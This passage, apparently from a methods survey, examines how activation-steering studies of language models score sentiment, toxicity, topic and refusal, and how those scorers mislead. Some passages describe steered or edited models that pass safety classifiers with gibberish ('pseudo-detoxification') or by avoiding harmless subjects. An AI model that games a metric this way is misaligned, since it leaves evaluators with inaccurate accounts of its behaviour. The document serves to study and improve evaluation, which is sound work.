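On news articles, the smallest Llama model's sentiment scores changed with strength as follows. Both scorers use a scale from −1 to 1.

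| Steering strength | VADER | BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| −1 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The table alone suggests that a strength of 2 is the best setting for positive summaries, but a single text can reach a VADER score of 0.86 with word scores that total only about 6.5, which four uses of "good" would exceed. VADER's scores also bunched together near the top, and their standard deviation fell from about 0.5 without steering to 0.1 at a strength of 2, so VADER could no longer distinguish between summaries very well.

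In a larger Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, both sentiment scores kept rising up to a steering strength of 5. Braun and colleagues found that text quality dropped substantially in every model once the strength went beyond 2 in either direction. At first, the models invented facts that suited the target. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with it. The damage was milder for sentiment than for toxicity, but it did not lower either sentiment score, whereas the topic scores did fall at a strength of 5.

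The agreement between VADER and the BERT model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They work differently, but both respond to positive words, so they can make the same mistake on the same text. A classifier with only sentiment labels also can't label text as nonsense. It must divide its probability among those labels, and it will usually assign most of it to "positive" when given a string of cheerful words.

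In one of their examples, a model steered away from toxicity summarized an article about household energy bills. It wrote about "the happy and the growing aspects of the relationships" and repeated "positive" many times. "Happy" and "positive" both raise VADER's total, even though the passage has no clear meaning and almost nothing to do with energy bills.

The invented facts are harder to notice because the text is still readable. One article was about criticism of the airline Finnair for its statements on flying over Ukraine. With positive steering, the summary began with the claim that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. Braun and colleagues checked 25 summaries by the smallest Llama model at each of three steering strengths and counted contradictions of the source article. They found 4 without steering, 10 at a strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. A sentiment scorer is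 not given the article, so it scores a false cheerful statement as highly as a true one.

Braun and colleagues checked some of their scorers against a judge model, GPT-5 mini, on a sample of 250 summaries. The judge's average fluency rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.45 at a strength of 2 and 0.27 at a strength of 5. Distinct-2 also fell, from 0.93 to 0.53 and 0.44. But the DistilBERT readability score was best, at 0.2, at a strength of 2, where fluency had already halved, possibly because the scorer rates short, repeated words as easy to read. The check covered only fluency, faithfulness to the article and readability, so it does not directly support the sentiment or toxicity scorers.

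A simple precaution is to run a repetition test first, report how many texts fail it, and average the sentiment scores over the rest. This excludes texts that loop, but not texts that contain invented facts.

Toxicity steering degraded the text most. Models with safety training wrote little toxic text until the steering strength was high enough to make their sentences incoherent, and one summary became a single swear word repeated. At a strength of 2, Toxic-BERT gave the smallest Llama model's summaries an average toxicity of 0.27, while the RoBERTa classifier gave them 0.04.

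## Toxicity classifiers

Researchers studying toxicity often have the model continue each prompt many times and report the score of the worst continuation. They rarely report a plain average, such as the 0.27 and 0.04 that two classifiers gave the same set of steered summaries. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the worst-continuation score, along with a dataset of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from web pages. It used Perspective, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, part of Google, to score the texts. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1, and most studies call a text toxic at 0.5 or above.

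### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

For each prompt, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. They also reported toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

This invented example has four prompts and five continuations of each.

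| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest of all five | Highest of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.03, 0.04, 0.20, 0.07, 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.30, 0.91, 0.55, 0.15, 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.02, 0.06, 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

With all five continuations, the expected maximum toxicity is 2.18/4, or 0.55, and the toxicity probability is 2/4, or 0.50. With only the first two, they are 0.28 and 0.25. Both are higher with five because a larger sample gives the same model more chances to write something toxic. The average score hardly changes, at 0.21 for all five and 0.19 for the first two.

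If each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic text among k continuations is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being classified as toxic, the chance that at least one is classified that way is 10% with 5 continuations, 18% with 10, 40% with 25 and 87% with 100. Gehman and colleagues found that the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-2's unprompted text also rose with the number of samples, from 0.44 over 25 texts to 0.65 over 100.

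Toxicity scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same number of continuations. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses 10. HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models, uses 5, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

The number of continuations can differ within one paper. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 per prompt for ordinary GPT-2 but only 10 for PPLM, an early steering method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust a model's activations, because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.17 for PPLM and 0.48 for GPT-2. By the formula, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 0.37 with 25 continuations, so part of its advantage may have come from the smaller sample.

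### Human ratings of detoxified text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgement. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They trained new versions of the model without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.
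- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first with a score below 0.01. If none was that low, it picked the lowest.
- **Steering.** They applied PPLM.

All three together lowered the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones.

For the human study, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations per setting, and at least three people rated each one. They included extra texts with high Perspective scores, since a random sample would have contained few, and weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling. The raters' agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

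Average human and Perspective toxicity scores fell together and ranked the settings in largely the same order, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives.

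Many of the false positives mentioned an identity group. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw had found this weakness in an early version of its Perspective API, which scored "I am a gay man" as toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Incoherent text probably doesn't explain the false positives, because the raters found the detoxified models' writing almost as grammatical and comprehensible as the original model's.

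Dialect affected the scores too. Welbl and colleagues prompted two of the models with tweets in African-American English and in the English more typical of white Americans, and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

| Model | Toxicity probability, African-American English | Toxicity probability, white-aligned English | Human average, African-American English | Human average, white-aligned English |
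|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective rated the continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic before and after filtering, while people saw no clear difference. The human averages have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so the study could have missed a small difference. The two measures also differ because toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 texts, while the human score is an average.

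The 20-token limit can also cut a word in half, so that "assistant" ends as "ass" and triggers the classifier. Welbl and colleagues repeated the automatic evaluation with longer texts and removed unfinished sentences. The overall results were similar, so cut-off words don't explain the main findings. However, Perspective's scores tended to match human judgments better on longer texts.

### Why false positives take over

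When a detoxification method works well, most of the texts that a toxicity classifier still flags may be harmless. The method removes the openly abusive texts, which the classifier would have detected easily, but leaves the harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 texts as a model becomes less toxic.

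| Toxic texts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured toxicity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 17.6% | 91% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 5.9% | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 2.8% | 29% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.0% | 0% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but as the true rate of toxic text falls, its flags go from mostly right to entirely wrong. The measured rate falls too, which is why the averages in the human study could agree even though most of the high-scoring texts were harmless.

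Near the bottom of the table, the measured rate is a poor measure of the remaining toxicity. Eliminating the last 10 toxic texts lowers it by only 0.8 points. A model that stopped writing the 20 harmless but flagged texts would lower it by 2 points without becoming less toxic. If those texts are about gay people, the model would achieve the lower rate by avoiding the subject.

The classifier may also become less accurate, because the remaining toxic texts tend to be subtle. If it catches only 3 of these 10 texts, then 3 of its 23 flags are correct, or 13%.

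The same reasoning applies to a single score. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. When toxic and harmless texts are equally common, a score of 0.75 means a 75% probability, or odds of 3 to 1, that a text is toxic. If only 1% of a model's texts are toxic, the same score means a probability of about 3%.

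A recent study shows this shift in real data. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited the weights of chat models to make them refuse harmful requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a judge model, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. To check it, two people labelled responses from one of the models, Qwen2-7B. These are the results for 100 requests in English:

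| | Flagged by the classifier | Unsafe according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 84 | 88 | 96% |
| After editing | 7 | 3 | 96% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the classifier is reliable, but its flags were less accurate after editing. It flagged 7 of the edited model's responses, while people flagged 3. Since the two agreed 96% of the time, all four disagreements must be safe responses that the classifier flagged. So 4 of its 7 flags were wrong, compared with none of its 84 flags before editing. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, fell from 0.83 to 0.58. A program that called every response safe would have agreed with people 97% of the time on the edited model.

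### Steering and scoring with the same classifier

A classifier's errors do more damage when researchers use it to both steer and score a model. Suppose a researcher uses a classifier to sort the texts that define a steering direction, then steers the model away from the flagged ones. If 30 of every 100 flagged texts are harmless sentences about gay people, those sentences contribute 30% of the "toxic" average. Steering will tend to push the model away from that subject too, and avoiding the subject will improve the model's score from the same classifier.

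Filtering training data can have the same effect. Welbl and colleagues filtered theirs with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation. Training on the filtered data improved the models' toxicity scores from Perspective, but it also made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text, which those scores do not measure. The decline was greater for text about women than about men, and for African-American English than for white-aligned English.

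Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They describe a loop in which Perspective labels a system's training data and then scores its output, so a system that has learned Perspective's mistakes scores well.

They give DExperts as an example, but its link to Perspective is less direct than they suggest. The method adjusts a model's token probabilities using two other models of the same size or smaller, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used human-labelled comments from a Jigsaw competition. Perspective filtered the training data only for one of the methods DExperts was compared with. Still, Jigsaw supplied both the comments and Perspective, which scored the results, so the labels and the scores may reflect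 similar definitions of toxicity.

Liu and colleagues also had three crowd workers judge each of 960 pairs of continuations from 120 prompts. The workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. This result is compatible with the automatic one, where toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128, even though it looks much weaker. If all prompts were alike, a toxicity probability of 0.520 over 25 continuations would mean that only about 3% of GPT-2's individual texts were toxic. Most randomly chosen pairs would then contain no toxic text, so the workers would have seen little difference in toxicity. The human evaluation therefore supports the finding that DExperts reduces toxicity, but it can't confirm by how much.

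A simple check for circularity is to rescore the outputs with classifiers that were not used in training. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) reports such a check for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), trained with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The researchers compared standard training with several methods of selecting the training data, then scored new outputs with the reward classifier and three others. With one of two selection targets, every selection method gave much lower toxicity than standard training under all four classifiers, usually by about a factor of ten.

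This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the quirks of one classifier. It can't rule out errors that the classifiers share, and two of them were trained on the same collection of Jigsaw comments.

### When gibberish counts as safe

Checking that several toxicity classifiers agree also doesn't rule out gibberish, which they may all score as harmless because it usually contains no signs of abuse. Dong and colleagues give an example of this problem, which they call "pseudo-detoxification". When asked how to hack a cash machine, an edited model answers "Car. Car. Car. Car" instead of refusing, and a classifier would count that answer as safe.

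Dong and colleagues edited six models and tested each on 50 requests. With strong editing, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but in most of the models severe repetition replaced them. Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repeated text. Only Qwen2-7B stayed free of noticeable repetition, and they chose it for their human check. Their reported agreement of at least 95% therefore comes from the model least likely to expose this weakness.

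Steering can produce the same pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steered selected attention heads away from toxicity and scored the text with Detoxify, an open classifier. A judge model rated fluency from 0 to 2. These results are for prompts from ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with harmless rewrites:

| Model | Setting | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
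| Llama-3 8B | Unsteered | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3 8B | 36 heads, strength 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3 8B | 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | Unsteered | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 heads, strength 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 heads, strength 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Ranking the settings by toxicity alone would favour the two that produced the worst text. Wang and colleagues used the gentler settings for their main results, which lowered toxicity by about a fifth and kept most of the fluency.

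The human evaluation of CausalDetox agrees with the classifier at the gentler setting. Two people rated 60 Llama-3 outputs per condition without knowing which method had produced each one. Average toxicity fell by 23%, from 0.240 without steering to 0.184 with CausalDetox, while an older steering method scored 0.203. Detoxify's average over the same three datasets fell by 26% and put the methods in the same order. However, the drop in the human ratings amounts to only about three texts in 60, and the evaluation did not include the settings where fluency collapsed.

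Some studies try to exclude damaged text by comparing methods only at similar perplexity. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) considered only settings with a normalised perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5, where 1 is the unsteered level. The upper limit excludes most word salad, but the lower limit would admit almost any repetitive loop. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, two methods reduced Llama's toxicity by nearly the same amount, 0.128 and 0.125, at normalised perplexities of 0.51 and 0.34. Values that low could come from blander writing or from loops.

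Dong and colleagues solve the problem more directly by counting unsafe and repetitive responses together as failures. This total is easier to interpret than a weighted average of toxicity and another score, because the choice of weights can decide the result.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) shows how much the weights can matter. Park had a model rewrite offensive texts in two ways, by replacing only the harmful words and by rephrasing the whole sentence. On 30 pairs, the narrow edit scored higher 87% of the time when the score was based only on similarity to the original, but 23% of the time when it was based only on Perspective's toxicity reduction.

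People's preferences depended on how strong the text was. Thirty-one raters judged a larger set of 60 pairs, which included those 30. They preferred the full rewrite for 26 of the 30 milder texts and the narrow edit for one. For the 30 stronger texts, they split almost evenly, 13 to 14. No single weighting in Park's tests reproduced that difference, and neither did two judge models that saw the same 60 pairs.

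### How Perspective has changed

Perspective can give the same text different scores in different years because Jigsaw has retrained it without announcing every update. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 in 2020 to 0.01, and the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. However, the published dataset still contains the old scores, and researchers still use it to build steering directions. Saadatinia and colleagues, for example, took prompts with scores above 0.85 as their toxic examples. If they used the published scores, the sentence about the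 football club would have met that threshold.

Updates can also make a new method look better than it is. Authors often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers and run only their own outputs through Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of the detoxification method UDDIA, months after the UDDIA paper was accepted, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published figure would have overstated the new method's advantage by almost ten points because the classifier had changed.

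Rankings also changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd among the 37 models in HELM for its share of toxic texts, although the texts were the same. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish their outputs, record the date of scoring and rescore older outputs before comparing results.

Text length is a further problem for steering studies. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 80 to 90 English words). If a steered model's output becomes abusive in the third paragraph, the score may not reflect it.

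As of early December 2026, existing users can still reach Perspective, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close on December 31. Jigsaw stopped handling applications for access in February. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs, so new results will no longer be comparable with published ones. Researchers should check what their scripts do when a scoring request fails. Park's script assigns a score of 0.5, which many studies would count as toxic.

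Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can at least compare a replacement with it on the same texts. None of the obvious replacements is free of its problems:

- **Detoxify** learned from Jigsaw's data, and its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free, but the model behind it can change without a change of name.
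- **Guard models**, such as Llama Guard, take their definition of harm from a prompt, so two studies that use the same model may measure different things.

A downloadable classifier at least stays the same. *Whispering Experts* (2024) had already replaced Perspective with another classifier for this reason, but kept the standard 25 continuations. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores alongside them.

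## Keyword counts and embedding similarity as topic detectors

A topic should be easier to detect than toxicity, because a text about coffee usually contains the word "coffee". Studies that steer towards topics therefore often count keywords instead of using a classifier. Others compare an embedding of the topic's name with an embedding of the text. This can also detect texts about the topic that never use its name. Both methods can give a high score to text that just repeats the name.

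### Ways of counting keywords

The simplest test is whether a text contains any of a set of keywords. For their "weddings" direction, Turner and colleagues used nine: "wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". When they steered GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained at least one of these words, compared with about 2% without steering.

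Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, counted how many different words from a topic list appeared in a text, so repeating one word did not raise the count. Other studies count every occurrence or divide the count by the length of the text. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) measures the share of words that come from a topic list. It starts from published lists of hundreds of words for each of seven topics, such as space and politics, and expands them with synonyms.

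The table applies these measures to four invented texts. The last column uses a list of five words: "coffee", "espresso", "latte", "barista" and "café".

| Text | Contains "coffee" | Count of "coffee" | Share of words | Different words from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smell of coffee filled the kitchen before anyone else was awake. | Yes | 1 | 8% | 1 |
| She ordered an espresso and watched the barista froth the milk. | No | 0 | 0% | 2 |
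| I never drink coffee, so I brought a flask of tea. | Yes | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| "Coffee", twelve times in a row | Yes | 12 | 100% | 1 |

The loop gets the highest count and the highest share. The espresso sentence scores zero on every measure that counts only "coffee", but it has the highest number of different words from the list.

Some methods control the topic by making listed words more probable. If a study scores such a method with the same list, however long, the method gets credit for using those words even if the text as a whole is not about the topic. Yang and Klein therefore scored their outputs with related words that were not on the list given to the model. They also excluded most plurals, since a model pushed towards "planet" would probably write "planets" too.

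*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) presents a method that uses no word list, so its keyword scores would not have been comparable with those of methods that use one. The paper instead uses human raters to judge topic. They rated its method more successful than FUDGE in 53% of comparisons and less successful in 32%, and saw no difference in the rest.

### Missed words and false matches

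A text can be about a topic without naming it. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, a model guided towards space wrote about a "mysterious ship" before mentioning Earth. "Ship" was not on the list of space words, although it helped establish the setting.

The problem is worse for abstract concepts. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steered models towards single words, including "bank", "guilt" and "luck", and had a judge model rate the results. The judge's ratings matched human ratings least well on abstract words, where it was unclear whether a paraphrase should count. A story about someone who keeps finding money in the street is about luck even if the word never appears. The judge prompt in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by stating that a text may express a concept without using the exact words of its label.

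Keyword counts can also miss different forms of a word. A model that Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned to write about socks described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". An exact search for "socks" would miss this sentence. The usual remedy is lemmatisation, which reduces every word to its dictionary form, so that "socks" and "sock" match.

Searching for a string of letters is a cruder solution. A search for "sock" finds "socks", but a search for "wed", from the wedding list, also finds "Wednesday" and "followed". Macocco and colleagues' concepts include "car", "bus" and "liver", which appear inside "carrot", "business" and "deliver". Lemmatising the text and then searching for whole words avoids most of these errors.

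Keyword counts are less reliable when a word has several meanings. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and "groom" can mean a man getting married or one who looks after horses. When Bhalla and colleagues steered a Gemma model strongly towards San Francisco, one output named the painter Francisco Goya and then repeated "Francisco" until it ended. A search for "Francisco" would count this output as a success, while a search for "San Francisco" would not.

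Negation is less of a problem for topics than for sentiment, because "I never drink coffee" is still partly about coffee. But if the aim is to steer a model away from coffee, a keyword search would count "I would rather not talk about coffee" as a failure, even though the model has avoided the subject.

Longer texts are more likely to contain a keyword. If each stretch of 30 words has a 10% chance of mentioning coffee, a text of 300 words has a 65% chance of mentioning it at least once. Steering that only made the answers longer would therefore seem to make them more about coffee. Dividing the keyword count by length removes this advantage, but it also lowers the score of a long answer that covers the topic well and then moves on to something else.

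A text with a higher share of topic words isn't always better focused. Braun and colleagues scored the topic of news summaries with three measures based on a topic model, a statistical method that learns which words tend to occur together. One measure matched words by their dictionary forms, and another used the share of tokens belonging to the topic. For the smallest Llama model, the average score was 0.14 without steering, 0.16 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.25 at a strength of 2. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave 0.16. Too many topic words in a three-sentence summary crowd out the rest of the article, so the summaries that averaged 0.25 may well be worse than those that averaged 0.16.

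### Ten topics in 30 tokens

Bhalla and colleagues compared steering methods using keyword matching as the main measure of success. They chose ten topics that a program could easily detect: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They wrote 210 prompts that could plausibly lead to any of these topics, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Each model generated 30 tokens, and an output counted as a success if it contained the topic's word or phrase. They intended this as an easy test, to find out how well the methods could work under favourable conditions.

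These are some of the outputs they published for yoga, with coherence ratings from a Llama 3 model:

| Output | Contains "yoga" | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| An idea for a "virtual yoga studio" | Yes | 8 |
| A holiday in Costa Rica, with its yoga retreats | Yes | 7 |
| A yoga class in a tree, described twice | Yes | 6 |
| A favourite song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga", followed by a loop of "Yoga" | Yes | 3 |
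| "Yogaogaoga", continued to the end | Only inside a longer string | 2 |
| "In the midst of the forest", repeated | No | 5 |

The song that turns into a loop counts as a success, just like the holiday in Costa Rica. Whether "Yogaogaoga" counts depends on whether the program searches for whole words. The forest loop counts as a failure because the phrase the model repeats happens not to contain the keyword.

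At the highest strengths in the yoga examples, Logit Lens and Tuned Lens produced loops of yoga-related tokens, while the other steering methods looped on unrelated phrases. Both lens methods translate activations into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, so researchers can use them to raise the score of "yoga" directly. A comparison based only on keywords would therefore favour these two methods at high strengths, although all the methods had ruined the text.

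Bhalla and colleagues partly avoided this problem by plotting success against coherence. Among outputs whose coherence was within one point of the unsteered average, Logit Lens still succeeded about 50% of the time and Tuned Lens about 60%, more than most of the other methods. Loops alone don't explain their lead, but the test still favours methods that target a particular word. Another method used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features. A feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to represent beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it did not always produce the word "coffee", and a description of roasting beans without that word would fail the test.

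The limit of 30 tokens also affected the results. As a baseline, Bhalla and colleagues told the models to talk about the topic. They note that prompting's success rate approaches 100% as outputs get longer, but may be lower than expected at 30 tokens. A model might begin with a general remark and mention yoga only in its second sentence. The test therefore partly measures how soon the keyword appears. Even with this disadvantage, prompting combined success and coherence better than the steering methods did.

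Bhalla and colleagues also recorded the probability that the steered model assigned to topic-related tokens, which doesn't depend on the words sampled. This probability rose for every method and model, even when the steering failed the keyword test. It is more sensitive than the keyword test to whether steering had any effect, but it is even less informative about the quality of the text.

Perplexity did not help identify the damaged outputs either. Bhalla and colleagues computed it with Llama 3.1 8B and found that it did not match the coherence ratings. They suggest that repetition caused the mismatch. They concluded that the results were not particularly meaningful and put them in an appendix.

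An output can also be coherent and contain the keyword but be factually wrong. A Gemma model steered towards coffee wrote that the world's first coffee shop opened in Seattle in 1977, and the output got a coherence rating of 7.

### An answer made only of emojis

Keyword matching has the same weakness when the target is a feature of style. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered responses across 50 prompts and 150 concepts. A judge model labelled each response as understeered, successful or oversteered.

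In one example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the steering target is a response that contains emojis. A definition without emojis is understeered, and a definition with a few emojis is successful. A response with only emojis is oversteered because it doesn't answer the question, but an emoji counter would score it highest.

The judge's instructions explicitly describe this case and also require the label "oversteered" for empty responses. On a sample of 600 responses, the judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappa of 0.83).

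Some concepts in the study are rules that a program can check perfectly, such as using the word "key" at least twice. But the program can only separate understeered responses from the rest. It can't distinguish a good answer that follows the rule from nonsense that follows it.

Fan and colleagues also excluded prompt-concept pairs for which the unsteered response already succeeded. One of their prompts asks for a summary of a research abstract that mentions machine learning, and one of their concepts is a response that mentions machine learning. An unsteered summary would probably pass, so a keyword match after steering would not be evidence that steering worked.

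### Comparing a text with the concept's name

Concept similarity does not require an exact match. An embedding model turns the concept's name and the generated text into two lists of numbers, a and b. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. If the name had the embedding (3, 1) and the text had (2, 2), the similarity would be 8 / (3.16 × 2.83), or 0.89. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

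Macocco and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a type of model trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. They published five outputs with their similarity to "carrot" and their perplexity:

| Output | Concept similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about London's financial district and population | −0.001 | 14.41 |
| The start of a story about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 0.224 | 17.47 |
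| A factual passage about carrots as a source of beta-carotene | 0.542 | 5.15 |
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 0.600 | 4.29 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 0.699 | 50.31 |

The statement about London has a similarity of almost 0, as it should. The story about the rabbit scores higher even though it doesn't mention carrots, because rabbits and carrots are related. This helps when a text describes a concept without naming it, but it can also raise the score of a text that is only about a related topic.

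Among the three texts about carrots, the similarity scores don't follow the quality of the writing. The one-line question scores highest, followed by the loop and then the factual passage. Macocco and colleagues explain that the concept's name stands out more in a short text. "Carrot" is one of seven words in the question but one of 24 in the factual passage. A longer text is more likely to pass a keyword test but may have lower concept similarity.

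Adding perplexity makes the choice worse, because the loop has both higher similarity and lower perplexity than the factual passage. Any sensible combination of the two scores would rank the loop higher. The question is grammatical but has by far the highest perplexity of the five. It is short, and text rarely describes carrots as having a sound. The type-token ratio does separate the loop from the factual passage, at 0.17 for the loop and 0.58 for the passage.

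Concept similarity works much better on averages than on single texts. Averaged over all the outputs from each model and method, it tracked the judge's concept ratings very closely. For individual outputs, the values overlapped:

| Judge's rating for concept presence | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.153 |

The rabbit story's score of 0.224 is above the average for texts the judge rated 1. If the similarities at each rating follow a normal distribution, counting every text above 0.3 as a success would miss about 28% of the texts rated 2 and accept about 23% of those rated 1.

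The measure also depends on the concept having an unambiguous name. Macocco and colleagues use "organ" for a part of the body and "tank" for a vehicle, but the embedding of the word alone may also reflect the musical instrument or the fish tank. Embedding a short description instead might help, but not for targets such as "response with no punctuation", where the text's meaning has little to do with whether it follows the rule.

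### Comparing outputs with one another

Generation similarity is the average similarity across all pairs of outputs, so 1,000 outputs give 499,500 pairs. It is meant to detect a model that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt.

The five carrot outputs show how much a shared topic can raise this score. The similarity is 0.555 between the loop and the question, 0.474 between the loop and the factual passage, and 0.432 between the question and the factual passage. These three pairs average 0.49, compared with 0.21 for all ten pairs, although the three texts have little in common except carrots.

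Low similarity between outputs can also be misleading, because a damaged model may write a different kind of nonsense for each prompt, and its outputs may then score as low as varied and interesting answers.

### Comparing an output with its prompt

Instruction similarity compares the output with the prompt in the same way, to detect text that ignores the request. Macocco and colleagues give four examples:

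| Prompt | Output | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Narrate a conflict | Advice on skating alone or in a group | 0.04 |
| Narrate a journey | Travellers and athletes pack up as the sun sets over a lake | 0.33 |
| Tell about an innovation | Gutenberg's invention of the printing press | 0.49 |
| Describe a sound | A long definition of what sound is | 0.66 |

The advice on skating is clearly off topic, and its score is close to 0. But the output with the highest score defines sound in general and never describes a particular sound. The sentence about the rustling sock is a better response to the same prompt, although it doesn't contain the word "sound". The measure gives higher scores to answers that stay close to the wording of the prompt, while a good answer often has to introduce something new. For example, a model could reply to "Share an observation" by saying that the neighbour's lights have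 been on all night, which has little to do with the meaning of "share" or "observation".

The judge model often made the same mistake, accepting outputs that merely explained or expanded the prompt when human raters wanted an answer. Some of the agreement between instruction similarity and the judge's ratings may therefore come from this shared error.

Turner and colleagues used the same calculation to measure relevance when they steered models away from toxicity. The score fell from 0.369 to 0.329 for OPT and from 0.391 to 0.365 for Llama-3. Many of the prompts were the beginnings of toxic sentences, so a harmless continuation might differ from the prompt because it went off topic or because it dropped the hostile tone, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

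Refusals that restate the request, such as the reply about having no secrets to share, also get high similarity scores, but the judge rates them low on instruction following. If steering makes a model refuse more often, instruction similarity could stay high while the model answers fewer prompts.

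## Phrase lists for counting refusals

Chat models tend to refuse requests in the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". This makes refusal easier to detect with keywords than most topics, and many studies count refusals by searching each response for a list of these phrases. The refusal rate is the share of responses with a match. Responses without a match usually count as compliance, although the program has only checked that they contain none of the listed phrases.

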